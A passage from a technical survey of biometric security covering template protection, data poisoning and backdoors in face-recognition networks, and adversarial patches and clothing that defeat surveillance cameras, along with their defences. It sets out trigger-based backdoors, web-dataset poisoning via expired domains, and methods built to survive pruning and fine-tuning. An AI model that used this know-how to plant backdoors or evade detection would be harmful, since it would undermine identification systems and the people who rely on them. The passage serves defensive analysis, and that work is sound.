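Rotation leaves matching as accurate as before, but an inverter trained on ordinary templates doesn't work on rotated ones. However, anyone who learns *R* can rotate the templates back. If the whole database shares one rotation and the embeddings have 512 numbers, an attacker could calculate *R* from the original and rotated templates of about 512 people, or more if the originals come from other photographs and so match only roughly. Giving each person a separate rotation prevents this, but a search must then rotate the new face separately for every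 record. That takes roughly 500 times as much arithmetic as comparing plain templates, unless the rotations have a simpler structure.

Designers can also use a transformation that nobody can fully undo because it destroys information, but this leaves the matcher less information to compare. *SlerpFace* (2024) describes a compromise that rotates templates towards random noise, so that a diffusion model given a rotated template generates a different-looking face. The system rotates each new reading in the same direction as the stored template, which keeps a genuine user's reading closer to that template than a stranger's.

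Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare biometric embeddings without decrypting them. The server multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted similarity score, which only the holder of the key can read. Small rounding errors hardly affect accuracy. The main difficulty is speed. If one encrypted comparison took a hundredth of a second, verification would feel instant, but searching 10 million records one at a time would take about 28 hours. Handling many records in one operation shortens this a lot, though it remains much slower than an ordinary search. The protection also depends on who holds the key. If the same administrators control the key and the database, an intruder who takes over their accounts gets both.

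Storing the template on the person's own card avoids a central copy, but security also depends on where the template is compared. ISO/IEC 24745 describes eleven arrangements for storage and comparison. If the card sends its template to a reader, a compromised reader can collect one from every visitor. Making the comparison on the card keeps the template there, though the card's small processor may need a simpler and less accurate matcher. The system also has to confirm that the card is genuine, since a forged one could approve anybody.

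| | Cancellable template | Homomorphic encryption | Storage on a card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a thief gets from the server | Altered templates, hard to use without the transformation | Encrypted templates, useless without the key | Nothing, if the issuer deleted its copy |
| Accuracy | Same with pure rotation, lower if the transformation destroys information | Almost the same | Same, or lower if the card needs a simpler matcher |
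| Time | Short for verification, long for searches with a separate transformation per person | Acceptable for verification, long for large searches | Short, but no search is possible |
| Main attacks | Working out the transformation | Stealing the key or exploiting similarity scores | Stealing or forging cards, compromising readers |

For everyday verification, the card seems the best of the three, because an intruder would have to steal templates one card or one reader at a time. It can't replace a central database for deduplication, because someone trying to enrol twice could leave the first card, and the record on it, at home. A government that needs both could search a central database only at enrolment, keep that database off the networks that serve banks and clinics, and use cards for everything else. People who lose their cards would then have to visit an enrolment office, which is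 a burden in a country where offices are far apart.

### Whether secrecy matters when faces are public

Some engineers consider most work on template protection misplaced. Anyone can photograph a face in the street or download a picture of it from social media, so a system can't be secure if it relies on the face staying secret. They argue that the money would do more good in liveness detection, which checks that the live person is present.

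Kim and colleagues produced faces without a stolen template or a photograph of the victim, using only the similarity scores that Amazon's Rekognition service returned for 100 pictures per person. The service accepted these faces 92.8% of the time at a threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Protecting the stored database could not have stopped this attack. An operator can block it by returning only a yes or no, and can make other attacks harder by limiting attempts.

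But this argument covers only impersonation, and a thief can also use a stolen database to identify people. Suppose a foreign government holds the fingerprints from the OPM breach, and an American official who once had a background check arrives at its border under a false name. The border officers scan his finger and find his real name. Liveness detection doesn't prevent this, because the finger is his own. A thief could use stolen face records in the same way. A government register links nearly everyone's face to a name, an address and an identity number, whereas a public photograph usually shows only what a person looks like.

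Fingerprints and irises are also less exposed than faces. People leave fingerprints on glasses and door handles, but collecting a million that way would take many thieves, while a single thief can copy a database. Either keeping the prints private or checking for a live finger might have prevented the thefts in Karnataka, which is a reason to do both.

Liveness detection will also miss some attacks, and a criminal with stolen data can try many victims. Suppose that a service stops 99% of injected faces and that 95% of the rest match. One attempt against each of a million accounts would still open 9,500 accounts. A stolen fingerprint also stays useful for the owner's lifetime, so detectors would have to keep stopping copies as they improve over decades.

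Priorities therefore depend on the trait and on what else the database contains. A phone app that checks faces for a single service probably gains more from better liveness detection and strict limits on attempts than from encrypted templates. For a national fingerprint register, keeping thieves from getting the data should come first, because no later check can stop them from using it to identify people.

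## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker who poisons the training data puts errors in the recognition network before the operator installs it, so he may not need the database. Copying the database would not change the software.

The crudest kind of poisoning lowers accuracy for everyone, for example by attaching wrong names to thousands of photographs. Ordinary tests reveal the damage, and the developer can go back to an older model. A subtler attacker poisons the data about one person, so that police cameras keep missing a particular wanted man while the average error rate hardly changes. Anyone who tests the system on that man's face will find the fault. A backdoor is harder to find, because the network treats every face normally, including the attacker's, until the picture contains a trigger it was trained to respond to, such as a certain pair of glasses. Patterns printed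 on clothing can also mislead a network, but they exploit weaknesses that exist even when nobody has tampered with its training.

### How a network learns a trigger

Training software adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's answers get further from the labels on the pictures. If some of the pictures contain a trigger, the software in effect solves

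$$\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{x \in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)), y^*\big) \right]$$

The first sum covers the ordinary pictures *x* in the set *D*, each with its correct label *y*. The second covers the poisoned set *P*, where *T(x)* is a picture with the trigger added and *y\** is the identity the attacker wants the network to report. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) call success on the first sum the attacker's utility goal and success on the second the effectiveness goal in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*. An attacker who only supplies data never has to run this calculation, because the developer's software treats poisoned pictures like any others and runs it on them too.

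The formula describes a network that picks a name from a fixed list. Government systems mostly have to recognise people who weren't in the training data, so they compare embeddings, and the attacker usually needs an accomplice. The accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and from then on anyone else who wears it matches the accomplice's record. If *e* is the embedding, *s* the similarity score and *t* the match threshold, the backdoored network gives

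$$s\big(e(T(x_A)),\, e(T(x_B))\big) \ge t \quad \text{for any two people } A \text{ and } B$$

while the same two people without the trigger still score like strangers.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of many people and labels them all as one identity. A reviewer who compares the pictures with their labels can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. The attacker may add the trigger only to pictures of the target identity, so that the network learns to rely on it. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, also describe a version that hides the features of one face in a photograph that still looks like a different person.

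### Sunglasses and other early triggers

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that about 50 poisoned pictures could give a face recognition network a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker didn't need to know the network's design or see the rest of the training data.

Most early tests added the trigger to the pictures digitally. For *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs and found that real objects could also work as triggers, and that they worked best near the centre of the face. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) pointed out that earlier experiments had used identical triggers in training and in the attack. In practice, a pair of glasses sits a little differently each time, so a backdoor's success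 depends on how much variation it tolerates.

These experiments mostly used networks that choose from a fixed list of names. Planting backdoors in networks that produce embeddings was difficult at first. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning*, found that simpler methods caused so many errors on ordinary faces that probably nobody would deploy the system. Their method avoided this problem but required control over the training procedure as well as the data.

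### One backdoor in a complete face recognition system

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of complete face recognition systems, showed that poisoned data alone is enough. They built 20 pipelines, each with a network that finds the face, a liveness detector and a recognition network, and they put a backdoor in only one of the three at a time. A face with the trigger has to get through every stage, so they multiplied the success rates:

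$$\text{survival} = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{passed as live}) \times P(\text{matched})$$

For a small patch that triggers a backdoor in the recognition network, one pipeline gave 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 0.198. The backdoor worked almost perfectly, but the liveness detector, which had no backdoor, rejected about 80% of the faces with the patch. The table shows other results for the same pipeline.

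| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Training data poisoned | Success on that network alone | Survival through the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face detector | Faint stripes across the face | 5% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Liveness detector | Faint stripes across the face | 10% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Liveness detector | Glasses | 10% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Recognition network | Faint stripes across the face | 5% | About 100% | 71.3% |
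| Recognition network | Small patch | 5% | 100% | 19.8% |

The most successful backdoor was in the face detector, which doesn't identify anyone. Besides finding the face, it marks the position of the eyes, nose and mouth, and other software uses these marks to straighten the picture. The same group introduced an attack on the marks in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025). The trigger makes the detector misplace them, so the later networks receive a crooked face unlike any they saw in training. They tend to pass it as live and to give crooked faces of different people similar embeddings. A buyer who examines only the recognition network would therefore miss this backdoor. (The two success rates in that row measure different things, which is why the second can be higher.)

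Clean-label poisoning of the recognition network was less reliable than dirty-label poisoning. With the small patch, only 4% of pairs matched at the last stage, compared with 98% for dirty-label poisoning. With stripes, the two versions did about equally well, at 92% and 95%.

An attacker without an accomplice has a much harder task. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make one trigger match people who had enrolled honestly. It worked at most 15.2% of the time, even when they tested the recognition network alone.

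Stripes across a whole face are easy to add on a computer but hard to wear, so the physical tests are better evidence about real attacks. The team trained a recognition network to respond to a beige sticky note held in the hand. The trigger always worked in digital tests. With ten people in front of a real camera, it got through the pipeline about 70% of the time when both pictures were taken on the same day, and about 20% when they were taken on different days. It could also fail if a hand hid two of the note's edges or someone had drawn on it. The 20% figure is more relevant to a government register, where months or years pass between enrolment and use. An official taking the enrolment photograph would also notice a sticky note, although glasses or make-up might not look suspicious.

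### Backdoors in liveness and deepfake detectors

An attacker who uses a backdoor in a liveness detector needs no accomplice, because the backdoor can let through a fake of someone who is already enrolled. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (September 2025), Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki hid the features of one fake, a face displayed on a screen, in training pictures of live people, with almost no visible change to the pictures.

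| Detector and test data | Live pictures replaced | Chosen fake passed | Average error before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 100% | 2.6%, 2.0% |
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 100% | 12.7%, 19.1% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 43% | 8.4%, 8.0% |

The average error is the mean of the APCER and the BPCER. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe it as almost unchanged for STDN, but it rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a careful developer would investigate. The larger limitation is the amount of poison, since someone who can replace half of the live pictures practically controls the dataset. The experiment therefore mainly concerns a dishonest supplier or employee, not an outsider who secretly adds a few files.

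Deepfake detectors, which services use against injected video, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) describes invisible triggers that made such detectors accept forged faces without changing their accuracy on other pictures.

### Templates that learn from each login

Some systems keep learning after installation. Faces age, so the software adds a new picture to the user's template after a successful login. If the template *c* is the average of *n* pictures, a new picture *x* changes it to

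$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n}$$

An attacker can exploit this by presenting a series of fakes, each similar enough to the victim to pass and slightly more like himself. The template drifts towards his face until the system accepts him without any disguise. Suppose that his face lies at a distance *L* from the original template, and that the system learns from pictures up to a distance *d* from the current one. If *n* stays fixed because the system discards old data, each fake moves the template by at most *d/n*. If the system keeps every picture, *n* grows and each fake has less effect. The attacker then needs at least roughly

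$$\frac{nL}{d} \ \text{fakes if } n \text{ is fixed}, \qquad n\left(e^{L/d} - 1\right) \ \text{fakes if the system keeps everything}$$

With *n* = 10 and *L* = 2*d*, that is 20 fakes in the first case and 64 in the second.

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) demonstrated the attack on a simple face matcher with 40 users. When the system discarded old data, an attacker's chance of acceptance rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five fakes, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. After five fakes, victims could still log in about as easily as before. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to other matchers and to systems that store several templates per person.

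*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) simulated a poisoning attack against neural networks. The attacker had one photograph of the victim and wore specially coloured glasses. When he knew which network the system used, the attack succeeded within ten attempts against 77% to 97% of victims, depending on the network, even though these systems kept old pictures. Systems that accept a face if it resembles any single stored picture were even more vulnerable, and two fakes were usually enough. When the attacker had to prepare the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to around 15%.

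To help prevent these attacks, the system can ask for a PIN before it updates a template, as Windows Hello did when Lovisotto and colleagues wrote, or require a closer match for an update than for a login. It can also check the direction of successive changes, because the attacker's fakes all shift the template towards the same face. In the simulation, such a check caught more than 99% of attacks by the second fake, at which point the system accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time. When set to miss attacks and reject legitimate updates at equal rates, the check rejected 5% to 8% of legitimate updates, and up to 15% of updates from people wearing glasses or sunglasses. A rejected update does the user little harm, since the old template stays in place.

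A national register can avoid the problem by changing templates only when an official is present, but it will then falsely reject people more often as they age, and they will have to go to an office to correct the errors.

### Can outsiders reach the training data?

Some researchers think that work on poisoning overstates the danger, because real attackers have no access to a vendor's training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, call such attacks "far from feasible" and propose one that does not alter the training data. An accomplice enrols wearing a patch that dominates the embedding produced by an honestly trained network, and anyone who later wears the same patch can match the accomplice's record. They tested the attack on six recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, and its success rate reached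 100% in the best cases. In the pipeline from the table above, it survived 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than the small-patch backdoor. An attacker with an accomplice who can enrol this way may therefore gain little from also poisoning the recognition network.

The objection is convincing for a company that photographs its own volunteers and trains its networks in-house, but weaker for developers who collect pictures from the web. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that in 2022 someone could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large general image collections for about $60.

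Whether a small amount of poisoned data is enough depends on the attack. Le Roux and colleagues found that their recognition backdoor worked more than 99% of the time when they poisoned 0.05% of the data, but almost never at 0.01%. They trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so a poisoned picture appeared in about every second batch at 0.05% and about every tenth at 0.01%. They attribute the difference to the network forgetting the trigger when too much time passes between examples.

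Developers who don't train their own networks have to trust whoever does. Zhao and colleagues describe two routes for attack. In the first, a cloud platform that trains a customer's network, or an intruder on that platform, can alter the data and the training schedule. In the second, someone publishes a finished model for others to download and controls everything about it. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, notes that users increasingly rely on third-party models and so give up oversight of how they were made. A government may not know it has given up this oversight if its vendor adapted a downloaded model and sold it under the vendor's name.

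There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a deployed biometric system. This is some evidence that attackers have found easier methods, such as bribing an enrolment officer. It is only weak evidence that no backdoors exist, because a single false match caused by a backdoor would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Defences and their limits

The cheapest defence is to record where every picture came from and store a hash of each, so that later users can tell if someone has replaced it. The hash doesn't help if the picture was poisoned before the publisher hashed it. Provenance records would also help vendors show that they meet the EU AI Act's duty to counter data poisoning.

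Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many identities and limiting the number of pictures of each. Their training set, MS1MV2, has about 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people, roughly 70 per person. An attacker would need 2,900 pictures of a single target identity to poison 0.05% of it. A cap of 500 pictures per person would keep that identity below 0.01% of the data, a level at which the attack failed. An attacker might still find a trigger that the network learns from fewer examples.

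They also tested a defence that works during training. Networks learned the small-patch trigger faster than they learned to recognise faces, so the software removed the ten identities learned fastest, one at a time. This eliminated the backdoor in all five network designs they tried, but nine of the ten removed identities were innocent. Only the developer can use this method, and it depends on the trigger being easy to learn.

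Other methods look for outliers. Some examine the training pictures, assuming that the network represents poisoned ones differently from clean ones, but Zhao and colleagues list several attacks designed to remove that difference. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) examined the finished network instead. They modelled the normal variation in the weights of 18 clean face networks, then perfectly separated 12 other clean networks from 22 with backdoors. However, a buyer would need clean training data and enough computing power to train a set of clean networks, and could then deploy one of those instead.

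Pruning and fine-tuning are ways to repair a suspect network. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary pictures, since these may respond only to the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean data to try to erase the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues designed a method that evades both by making the backdoor use the same neurons as normal recognition. Averaged over eight attacks and eight defences, it raised the survival of backdoors from 39%, already too high for a border gate, to 62%. They tested it on small pictures of objects and traffic signs, not on faces.

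Trigger detection looks for the signal that activates a backdoor. An early tool, Neural Cleanse, searched for a small pattern that would make the network give the same answer for everyone. Wahida and colleagues note that it can miss triggers that are spread over the face or look natural. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) therefore presents a method for testing whether a network responds to a wearable object, such as a particular pair of sunglasses.

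Wahida and colleagues propose TrueBiometric, a system that runs each photograph through five general-purpose AI models and flags it if at least three detect anything suspicious. In a test on 200 face photographs, it caught all 27 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged six of the 173 clean ones. With so few poisoned examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. Screening a set the size of MS1MV2 would take 29 million queries and, at the same false alarm rate, flag about 200,000 clean pictures. It would also send people's faces to the companies that run the models.

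The system then tries to repair each flagged picture by changing its pixels until a network trained only on clean data gives the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report that this worked 100% of the time. But a developer who has such a network doesn't need the suspect one, and a login system can't know the correct name in advance. Small changes can also push almost any picture towards almost any label, so the result doesn't show that the method removed the trigger. The voting step is more useful, and newer models would probably do it better than those from 2025.

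Neither a liveness certificate nor a good score in an independent accuracy test can rule out a backdoor. The recognition networks that Le Roux and colleagues successfully backdoored made about as few errors on ordinary faces as the clean ones. A better test would be to photograph different people in the same glasses, hats and masks and check whether the system matches them to each other. This would reveal a backdoor triggered by a common object, but not one that needs an unusual pattern.

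For high-risk uses such as border control, the most practical safeguard may be to run two recognition networks from unrelated suppliers and investigate when they disagree. Le Roux and colleagues expect a defence of this kind to work against the accomplice attack, although they haven't tested it. It requires at least one clean network and uses more computing power. It would offer little protection if both suppliers started from the same downloaded model.

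### People who poison their own photographs

Some people use poisoning to avoid recognition. Fawkes, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it online. The changes are hardly noticeable, but they shift the photograph's embedding towards another person's. If a company builds its database from scraped copies of the altered photographs, its system learns the wrong features for that person and then fails to recognise them in an unaltered picture from a street camera. The developers reported at least 95% protection against recognition. LowKey, a similar tool from 2021, reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's recognition services to below 1% in its developers' tests.

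*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that tools that alter photographs to thwart facial recognition, such as Fawkes and LowKey, give a false sense of security. The user has to choose the changes before posting a photograph and can't update copies that a company has already scraped, so the user can't respond to what the company does next. The company can wait for a better network and run the old photographs through it. It can also download the tool, alter photographs of its own and train a network to ignore the changes. Both approaches worked against Fawkes and LowKey in the paper's experiments.

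Defenders of the tools can reply that protection for a year or two is still worth having, and that the tools make mass scraping more expensive. That seems reasonable for someone worried about casual searches by strangers. Short-term protection is much less useful to a dissident, whose old photographs may matter to the police for decades. The tools also do nothing against a government that searches its own passport or identity register, because an official took those photographs or the person supplied them unaltered.

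## Patterns that mislead surveillance cameras

To mislead a surveillance camera without breaking into it, a person has to change what is in front of the lens. Altering photographs before posting them doesn't help, because the camera takes new ones. Researchers have misled cameras with patterns on spectacles, clothes, skin and phone screens. Such a pattern may look like odd decoration to a person, but the camera's image of it is an adversarial example, an input that causes a trained network to miss someone or misidentify them.

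### How software finds a misleading pattern

A toy example shows why tiny changes can matter. Suppose that a network's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

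Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like a sum for the method to work. Software calculates how each pixel affects the score, adjusts every pixel slightly, and repeats this many times.

In a street, the attacker controls only the part of the picture that he wears or carries, so the change has to be local, though it can be large. It also has to survive printing and work from different angles and distances and in different light. The software therefore looks for the pattern *p* with the lowest average score:

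$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\big[\,c\big(A(x,p,r)\big)\big]$$

Here *A(x, p, r)* is the picture *x* with the pattern *p* added under random conditions *r*, and *c* is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a person. If *c* drops below a threshold, often around 0.5, the detector reports no person. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective of this kind and adds terms that also disturb the box the detector draws around a person.

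*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested patches on road signs and household objects in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Patches optimised without the averaging almost always failed once the camera moved.

### Hiding, avoiding a match and passing as someone else

A person detector only checks whether part of an image contains a person. It relies on features that people share, so one pattern can hide many wearers.

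Face recognition gives the attacker two possible aims. To avoid a watchlist match, he has to keep the similarity *s* between his new embedding and his own template *v* below the threshold *t*. To pass as someone else, he has to bring the similarity with that person's template *w* up to the threshold:

$$s\big(e(A), v\big) < t \;\text{ to avoid a match}, \qquad s\big(e(A), w\big) \ge t \;\text{ to impersonate}$$

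Impersonating a chosen person is much harder than evading recognition. If embeddings have 512 numbers and point in random directions, the similarity between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. A match threshold of 0.4 is nine times that. Almost any large change therefore moves a face away from its own template without bringing it near anyone else's, and only a tiny share of changes bring it near the chosen person's. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but impersonation is still harder.

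An impersonator also needs pictures of the victim, and Chen and colleagues point out that each pair of attacker and victim normally requires its own pattern. As the view changed in Yuan and Zhang's tests, patches designed to produce one chosen answer stopped working sooner than those designed to produce any wrong answer.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an optical attack that creates an illusion in the space between the face and the camera, adding another person's features. The illusion fooled face recognition, liveness detection and morph detection at the same time, and its physical tests covered five open-source recognition models. Because the attack requires equipment close to the camera, it is more plausible at an unattended kiosk than on a street.

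The consequences of only preventing a match also differ by system. A border gate sends a traveller it cannot match to an official. A watchlist camera raises no alarm, because it cannot distinguish him from the thousands of other passers-by who match nobody.

### From spectacle frames to whole outfits

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed coloured spectacle frames that misled a face recognition network. It identified one wearer as the film star Milla Jovovich, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) reports that a later study generated the spectacle frames with a neural network, and that even the study's least successful attempt misled the software in 81% of video frames. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues hid people from a person detector with a printed patch on cardboard. They designed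 the patch to minimise the highest detection score in each training picture, while keeping the patch smooth and its colours printable.

A flat patch has to face the camera to work, so researchers moved on to whole outfits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two people turning in circles. *AdvTiles* (2026) tested camouflage clothing from every side. Thermal cameras record heat instead of colour, so misleading them takes different patterns, such as those in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026). Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, used one outfit against both visible-light and thermal cameras. They filmed five volunteers with an iPhone 13 Pro and a professional thermal camera,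 indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, 2025) had ten people wear a printed patch on their faces and walk towards a camera. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (*From Pixels to Reality*, 2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera, whose software they couldn't inspect, with patterns shown on a phone held near the face. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (*Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026) painted the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs.

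| Test | System | Conditions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN person detector | 4 m, all sides | Missed the wearer in 96% of frames |
| *AdvTiles* | Person detector | All sides | Missed the wearer over 90% of the time at most angles |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | YOLOv9, thermal | Indoors and outdoors | Missed the wearer 80% and 77% of the time (7% and 8% in ordinary clothes) |
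| Zhu and colleagues | Five detectors, visible and thermal | 2–15 m, all sides | Missed the wearer 61–79% of the time (9–20% in ordinary clothes) |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | ArcFace and FaceNet | Walking towards the camera | Misidentified 63–72% and 92–99% of frames |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Commercial face camera | Five volunteers | Failed to name the user in 48–56% of trials |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Ten face recognition models | Five poses, two distances | Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |

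Detectors miss some people even in ordinary clothes, so Zhu and colleagues' average of 71% includes a baseline of about 14%. The high FaceNet figures reflect FaceNet's weakness as much as the patch's effectiveness. In a digital test, a plain grey rectangle defeated FaceNet 16% to 24% of the time, but ArcFace only about 2% of the time.

### From the laboratory to the street

These attacks work better in simulations than in real life. Zhu and colleagues' clothing succeeded 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71% on real people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' best pattern cut average recognition accuracy to 26% in AI-generated pictures of painted faces, but only to 80% in photographs of real painted faces. Several of the more modern networks stayed above 90%. The pattern might work better against street cameras, because the photographs of each person were all high quality and taken on the same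 day, which made recognition easier.

Adversarial patterns usually work less well from further away. When Yuan and Zhang photographed their printed patches head-on, the patches worked about 60% of the time within three metres and 25% beyond that. Yan and colleagues tested nothing beyond 1.5 metres, which they call "far-range" for surveillance. *PapMOT* (2025), which attacked software that follows several people at once, found that its patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres. Many street cameras are further away than that. Patterns on clothing have a longer range because they cover more of the picture.

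Movement gives the camera more chances. If a detector misses someone in 71% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses him in ten frames in a row is

$$0.71^{10} \approx 0.03$$

In practice, errors cluster in time, because a pattern that works from the front may do so for several seconds and then fail when the wearer turns. Zhang and colleagues found that most defended detectors did best when the wearer stood side-on. But tracking software may ignore a person who appears in only one or two frames. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, therefore argue that success in single frames is a poor measure and that tests should follow a person's identity over time. An attack that makes the tracker swap two people's identities could do more harm than one that briefly hides someone.

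Attackers rarely know which network a camera uses. One of Zhu and colleagues' patterns fooled the detector it was designed for every time in simulation, but fooled YOLOv11 only 1% of the time. A pattern designed against several detectors fooled four others it was not designed for 76% to 99% of the time, so keeping the model secret is weak protection. For faces, the most realistic test of attacks on an unknown network is Leonenkova and colleagues' experiment with a commercial camera. Three older methods succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials, and the new methods in about half.

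An attacker can also learn from a service that returns similarity scores, though a street camera doesn't return any. Kaznacheev and colleagues used up to 20,000 comparisons to design a patch. They give the limit for the free tier of Microsoft's face service as 20 requests a minute. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons would take about 17 hours, so the limit delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

None of these patterns hides anyone from a human operator. A guard may well look longer at someone in a garish outfit, and detectives can later search the footage for that outfit. *Invisible Mask* (2018) also criticized Sharif's spectacles for drawing attention, and Sharif's group later conceded that the frames were conspicuous, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023).

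An attack's visibility hardly matters where nobody is watching. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that people in the industry worried more about cheap, visible attacks than about sophisticated, invisible ones. The paper's own example, a printed portrait under coloured light, passed an entire face recognition pipeline 88% of the time.

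### Defences and their cost

Adversarial training shows the network misleading pictures along with the correct answers. The developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss ℓ low even for the worst pattern the training software can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{p}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it requires finding a new worst-case change to every training picture, and the network learns to resist only the kinds of change it was trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of clothes designed to fool an undefended detector from 96% to 5%, but new clothes designed to fool the trained detector succeeded 77% of the time. The trained detector was also worse at finding small, distant people, which is a serious drawback for a camera covering a public square.

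Patch detection looks for a suspicious region and blanks or smooths it before the detector runs. It can work well on the attack it was made for. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres and found that two such defences, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively removed them. But NAPGuard made no difference to Zhang and colleagues' clothes, which still succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 83% under LGS. One outfit beat all nine defences in the study at least 65% of the time.

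Blanking suspicious regions of an image can also erase people who are not trying to evade detection. One defence, PAD, did well in digital tests but tended to mistake people for patches when the 2025 comparison used real photographs. Zhang and colleagues simulated people in clothes with a harmless random pattern and measured average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false detections. Average precision was 89% without a defence and 48% with a defence called SAC, which did nothing to stop the adversarial clothes.

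Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee for patches up to a certain size. In one version, the system makes many partial views of a picture, classifies each separately and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most *k* views, it can take *k* votes from the winner and give them to the runner-up. The result is certain to stand if

$$n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{runner-up}} > 2k$$

If a patch touches 15 of 100 views, a vote of 70 to 30 is safe because the patch can shift it no further than 55 to 45. But each view contains less information than the whole picture, so accuracy on ordinary images falls, and the extra classifications take time. An outfit that touches 60 views could overturn even a unanimous vote, so the guarantee suits small stickers better than clothing.

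Operators can also compare frames and sensors, and check cases where a person vanishes in the middle of an empty square or appears on the thermal camera but not the ordinary one. Zhu and colleagues' outfit defeated YOLOv11 61% of the time in visible light and 64% in thermal images. If the misses were independent and the system raised an alert when either camera detected someone, the wearer would escape both in about 39% of frames. This requires a second camera and produces more false alarms, roughly twice as many if both cameras produce them equally often. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining such partial defences, since none works against every pattern, camera and distance.

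### Licence-plate readers

A license plate reader finds the plate in a picture, reads its characters and checks the number against a list of wanted vehicles. An attacker can try to make the plate unreadable, cause a misreading, or pass as another car. Reading plates is easier than recognizing faces because plates follow a standard design, but one wrong character can produce another driver's number. If a reader gets each of seven characters right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it misreads about 7% of plates even without an attack.

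Impersonation is easier with number plates than with faces. A criminal can copy the number of a similar car, and the plate reader will read the false plate correctly, so a more robust network doesn't help. The operator can compare the car's make and colour with the vehicle register and look for impossible journeys. A number that appears at two cameras 100 kilometres apart within 20 minutes implies a speed of at least 300 kilometres an hour. Outdated registers and resprayed cars will cause false alarms, so an officer should look at the picture before stopping anyone.

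### Writing in the scene

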